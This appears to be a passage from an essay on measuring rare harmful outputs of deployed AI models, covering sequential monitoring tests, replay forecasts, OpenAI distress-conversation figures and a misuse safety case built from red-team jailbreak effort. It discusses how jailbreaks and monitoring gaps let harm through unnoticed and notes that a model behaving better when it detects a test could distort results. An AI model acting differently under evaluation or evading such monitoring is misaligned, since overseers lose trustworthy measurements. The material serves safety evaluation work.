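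A sequential test, like the one for dangerous capabilities, avoids both problems by keeping a running score. Suppose the normal rate is 1 in 10,000 and the company wants to know if it triples. A daily sample of 30,000 then contains 3 harmful responses on average before the change and 9 after it. If reviewers find x harmful responses, that result is 3^x × e^−6 times as likely at the tripled rate as at the normal one. Adding up the logarithms gives

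new score = max(0, old score + 1.10x − 6)

The company raises an alarm when the score passes 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. This is the cusum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. With this threshold, false alarms come at least 1,000 days apart on average, and a real tripling triggers the alarm within two days slightly more than half the time. By then about 60,000 harmful responses have reached users.

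Rarer harm takes much longer to detect. If the normal rate is 1 in a million, the same test with the same sample takes about six months to detect that the rate has tripled.

Repeated analysis can mislead researchers too. Williams and colleagues tested whether their forecasts from replayed ChatGPT conversations beat forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The p-value was 0.13 with their first forecasts, 0.006 after they improved the method, and 0.047 after they corrected errors they found after they knew the outcome. Because they registered the test in advance and published all three results, readers can see how much the result changed. They state that the last figure does not count as confirmation.

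### What an update does to earlier evidence

Daily samples add up only while the system stays the same. After a month without a harmful response, the reviewers would have read 900,000 responses and could lower the bound to 1 in 300,000. If the company changes the model or the filter every two weeks, the count never exceeds 420,000 and the bound never falls below 1 in 140,000, which would allow about 700 misses a day. Changes are frequent. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two documents about updates to a single model, GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026.

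Newer versions are not always safer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

Tests that compare a new version with the old one can also be too small to detect a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced in ChatGPT, except on gore and sexual content, and OpenAI added a further safeguard for sexual content. The extremism scores, such as 0.943 and 0.925, are consistent with a test of only 53 prompts. On a test that size, a model could fail eight times instead of three without the difference being significant.

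If only the filter changes, the company can reuse some of its old evidence. It can run stored responses through both versions of the filter and review only those that the old one blocked and the new one allows. Its earlier findings still hold for responses that both versions allow. This doesn't work when the model changes, because the new model writes different responses.

Companies also replay old attacks against new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company did this with known jailbreaks before releasing the model. In a separate test with a fixed set of attack prompts, half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. Such prompts are a better guide to new attacks than prompts like those the model was trained on. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note to its section on alignment, saying that the absence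 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed public figures on a rare harm in ordinary use concern users in distress. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to such users, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses and giving advice. The estimates below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October.

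| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Hard test, responses meeting the standard: earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Hard test, responses meeting the standard: updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
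| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The user figure for suicide counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*), so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07 percent is about 560,000.

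Each hard test had more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them. A 9 percent failure rate on the suicide test therefore doesn't mean that 9 percent of real conversations about suicide go wrong. For real use, OpenAI published only the percentage by which the rate of bad responses fell. A 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still got a bad response. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million people got one, that would be 12,000 people a week.

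Estimates of how many users show signs of distress depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 healthy users, the estimate would be 0.07 percent even if there were no real cases. The detector could also miss many real cases. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error and warns that the numbers may change significantly as its methods improve, but it did not publish the detector's error rates.

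The clinical judgments used as the standard are also uncertain. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. If they err independently and equally often, 74 percent agreement means that each is wrong about 15 percent of the time, which is higher than the 3 to 9 percent failure rate on the hard tests. The improvement from 27 to 92 percent is too large for disagreement among raters to explain, but a difference between 91 and 93 percent would mean very little.

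### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since published actual rates. Williams and colleagues drew their replays from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases of GPT-5 models, and had GPT-5 check the new model's replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

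| Kind of bad reply | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Of the 11 forecasts for forbidden content, 8 were too low. Over all 20 kinds of behaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. They were better at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts.

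Another advantage of replays over written tests is that models rarely recognise them. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of the written tests as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of the replays and 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the replay figures.

Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their noticing. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least 10 times among about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. This gave a limit of 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 cases in the sample. If the audit were certain to catch even a single case, and only one new kind were considered, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000. The more realistic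 assumptions therefore raise the limit almost sevenfold. At 100 million replies a day, a new failure could produce up to 2,900 bad replies daily without exceeding the limit.

A replay will probably miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to go wrong and weighting the results to correct for this, but they say the method fails if the danger comes from a new ability that none of the old conversations would trigger.

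The sample also excludes business accounts, the programming interface, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history. These exclusions matter for a safety filter because someone trying to get weapons instructions has good reason to use one of those routes.

Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one without relying on the company.

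OpenAI now uses replays in its release documents. In July 2026 it forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It expected sexual content to rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 and bad responses on mental health to fall from about 30 to 20. OpenAI called the other changes too small to distinguish from noise. It did not correct for testing many categories, and at the significance level it used, up to 1 in 10 unchanged categories would appear to have changed. The forecasts also cover what the model writes, not what its safeguards let through, so they measure only the generator's share of the harm rate.

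These forecasts are about one-seventh of the GPT-5.4 figure for harassment and about four times the figure for bad mental health responses, but changes in definitions and methods may account for much of both differences. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had since changed how it ran replays. Earlier evidence can therefore become out of date when the measurement methods change, as well as when the model does.

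OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, though this comparison again doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### A safety case for misuse

A company releasing a model with a dangerous ability has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. No single measurement so far is enough to decide this, so a safety case has to combine them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes that have slowed the company's releases.

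*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out how a company could build one of the second kind. It considers a novice attacker with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The argument is that, although some harmful answers will get out, the assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm per year.

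The company first hires a red team that is more skilled than the novices and pays it well for success. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered, and each team member tries to get them answered despite the safeguards. The company records how long each further answer takes, which gives a curve of effort for each person instead of a pass or fail. Anthropic's finding that one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to discover is a point on such a curve.

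Account bans would interrupt the work, so the company measures their effect separately. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and, for each ban, adds to their hours the time a second team needed to open a new account. If someone worked for 40 hours and would have lost 8 accounts, each taking 5 hours to replace, the recorded effort is 80 hours.

### From effort to expected harm

To turn effort into risk, the company needs the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage from a successful one (D), the share of attackers willing to spend a given time t on an attempt, written f(t), and the chance of success after that time, p(t). The expected harm per year is

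a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The company calculates this with no AI assistant and again with the protected one. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through p(t), because an attacker who has to spend time getting round them makes slower progress. If r is the number of requests answered, Q the number an attacker would make per month with an unrestricted assistant, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, then

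p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

An attacker reaches the same chance of success as with an unrestricted assistant, but later.

For example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, lasting three months on average, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Without AI, each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and with an unrestricted assistant it adds 1 point. The red team finds that attackers must spend four hours getting around the safeguards for every hour of useful help, so they move at a fifth of the unrestricted speed.

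| | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.3% | 0.06 | $60 million |
| Unrestricted assistant | 3% | 0.6 | $600 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.6% | 0.12 | $120 million |

The protected assistant adds $60 million of harm a year. If the company's limit is $100 million, it can release the model. If the safeguards took up nine hours of the attacker's time for every useful hour, the attacker would do no better than without AI, and the added harm would be zero even though the filter still had misses.

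The calculation is valid only while the safeguards work. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the extra effort entirely, expected damage rises from $10 million to $50 million a month. A failure lasting one month adds $40 million and brings the year's total to exactly $100 million, and one lasting six months adds $240 million.

Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep working after release, searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on course to pass the limit, the company must repair the safeguards within a month or restrict access. They simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers need time to use a jailbreak. The one-month deadline therefore left a margin, though they chose it arbitrarily.

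OpenAI now does something close to this part of the scheme. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue the search after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again.

### Guesses about attackers

The result is proportional to the number of attempts, a, which comes from expert judgment. With 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the protected assistant in the example adds $180 million in harm and fails the test. The record of past attacks does little to narrow the estimate. Ten years without a successful attack would be consistent with the example's 0.06 successes a year without AI but also, by the rule of three, with 0.3 a year. If that higher rate came from five times as many attempts, the added harm would be $300 million.

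Attackers' skill matters as much as their number. If one attacker in five can get past the safeguards with no extra effort, the added harm rises from $60 million to $156 million, and if those attackers share their method with the rest, it reaches $540 million. Clymer and colleagues restrict their argument to novices, so a company would need a separate argument for a well-funded group. Their simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

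They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and recommend choosing cautious values. But the parameters are multiplied together, so setting five of them at twice the best guess raises the estimate 32-fold, and a company would then have to withhold models that are in fact safe. The model is more useful for finding which guesses matter than for producing a trustworthy total. In the example, cutting the time to repair a jailbreak lowers the estimate more than a modest improvement in the filter does.

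### Failures that nobody notices

The month allowed for repairs starts when the company notices the problem. If one attacker with a private jailbreak gets 20 harmful answers a day from the service with 100 million daily responses, reviewers who read 30,000 random responses a day have a 16 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 600 harmful answers in a month. Over three months, the chance rises to 42 percent. Random review can detect a jailbreak that thousands of people use, but to catch a single careful attacker, the safety case has to rely on the red team finding the same hole or on the attacker's failed attempts drawing attention to the account.

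The filter may also not be running at all. Clymer and colleagues' argument includes the claim that the company will keep its safeguards in place, and their evidence is the company's own procedures. The gap in filter coverage of Anthropic's contractor traffic lasted about eleven months, compared with one month in the example. Checking that the filter receives all the traffic it should is much easier than estimating its miss rate, and the safety case depends on both.

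### Harms that take one request

The scheme works best when an attacker needs many answers over many weeks, because each additional request takes more effort and gives the company another chance to notice. A sexualised picture of a real person takes one request and a few seconds, so the attacker's effort does not build up, and a repair a month later does not help the victim. For this kind of harm, the expected number of victims is close to the number of requests multiplied by the miss rate, and the company can reduce it only by lowering the miss rate or removing the function.

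With very large harms, the average can look acceptable while the worst case does not. In the example, the chance of at least one successful attack within five years is 26 percent without AI and 45 percent with the protected assistant. A company that tolerates $60 million a year in added expected damage also accepts that increase. If a successful attack caused a pandemic instead of $1 billion of damage, few people would accept the increase, and the limit would have to be so low that uncertainty about a, D and the attackers' skill would be many times larger. The company would then need a model that lacks the ability to help with such an attack, or would have to keep the model from the public.

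Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to justify when a small number of requests can do significant harm. They leave open how to handle harms that happen faster than a company can respond.
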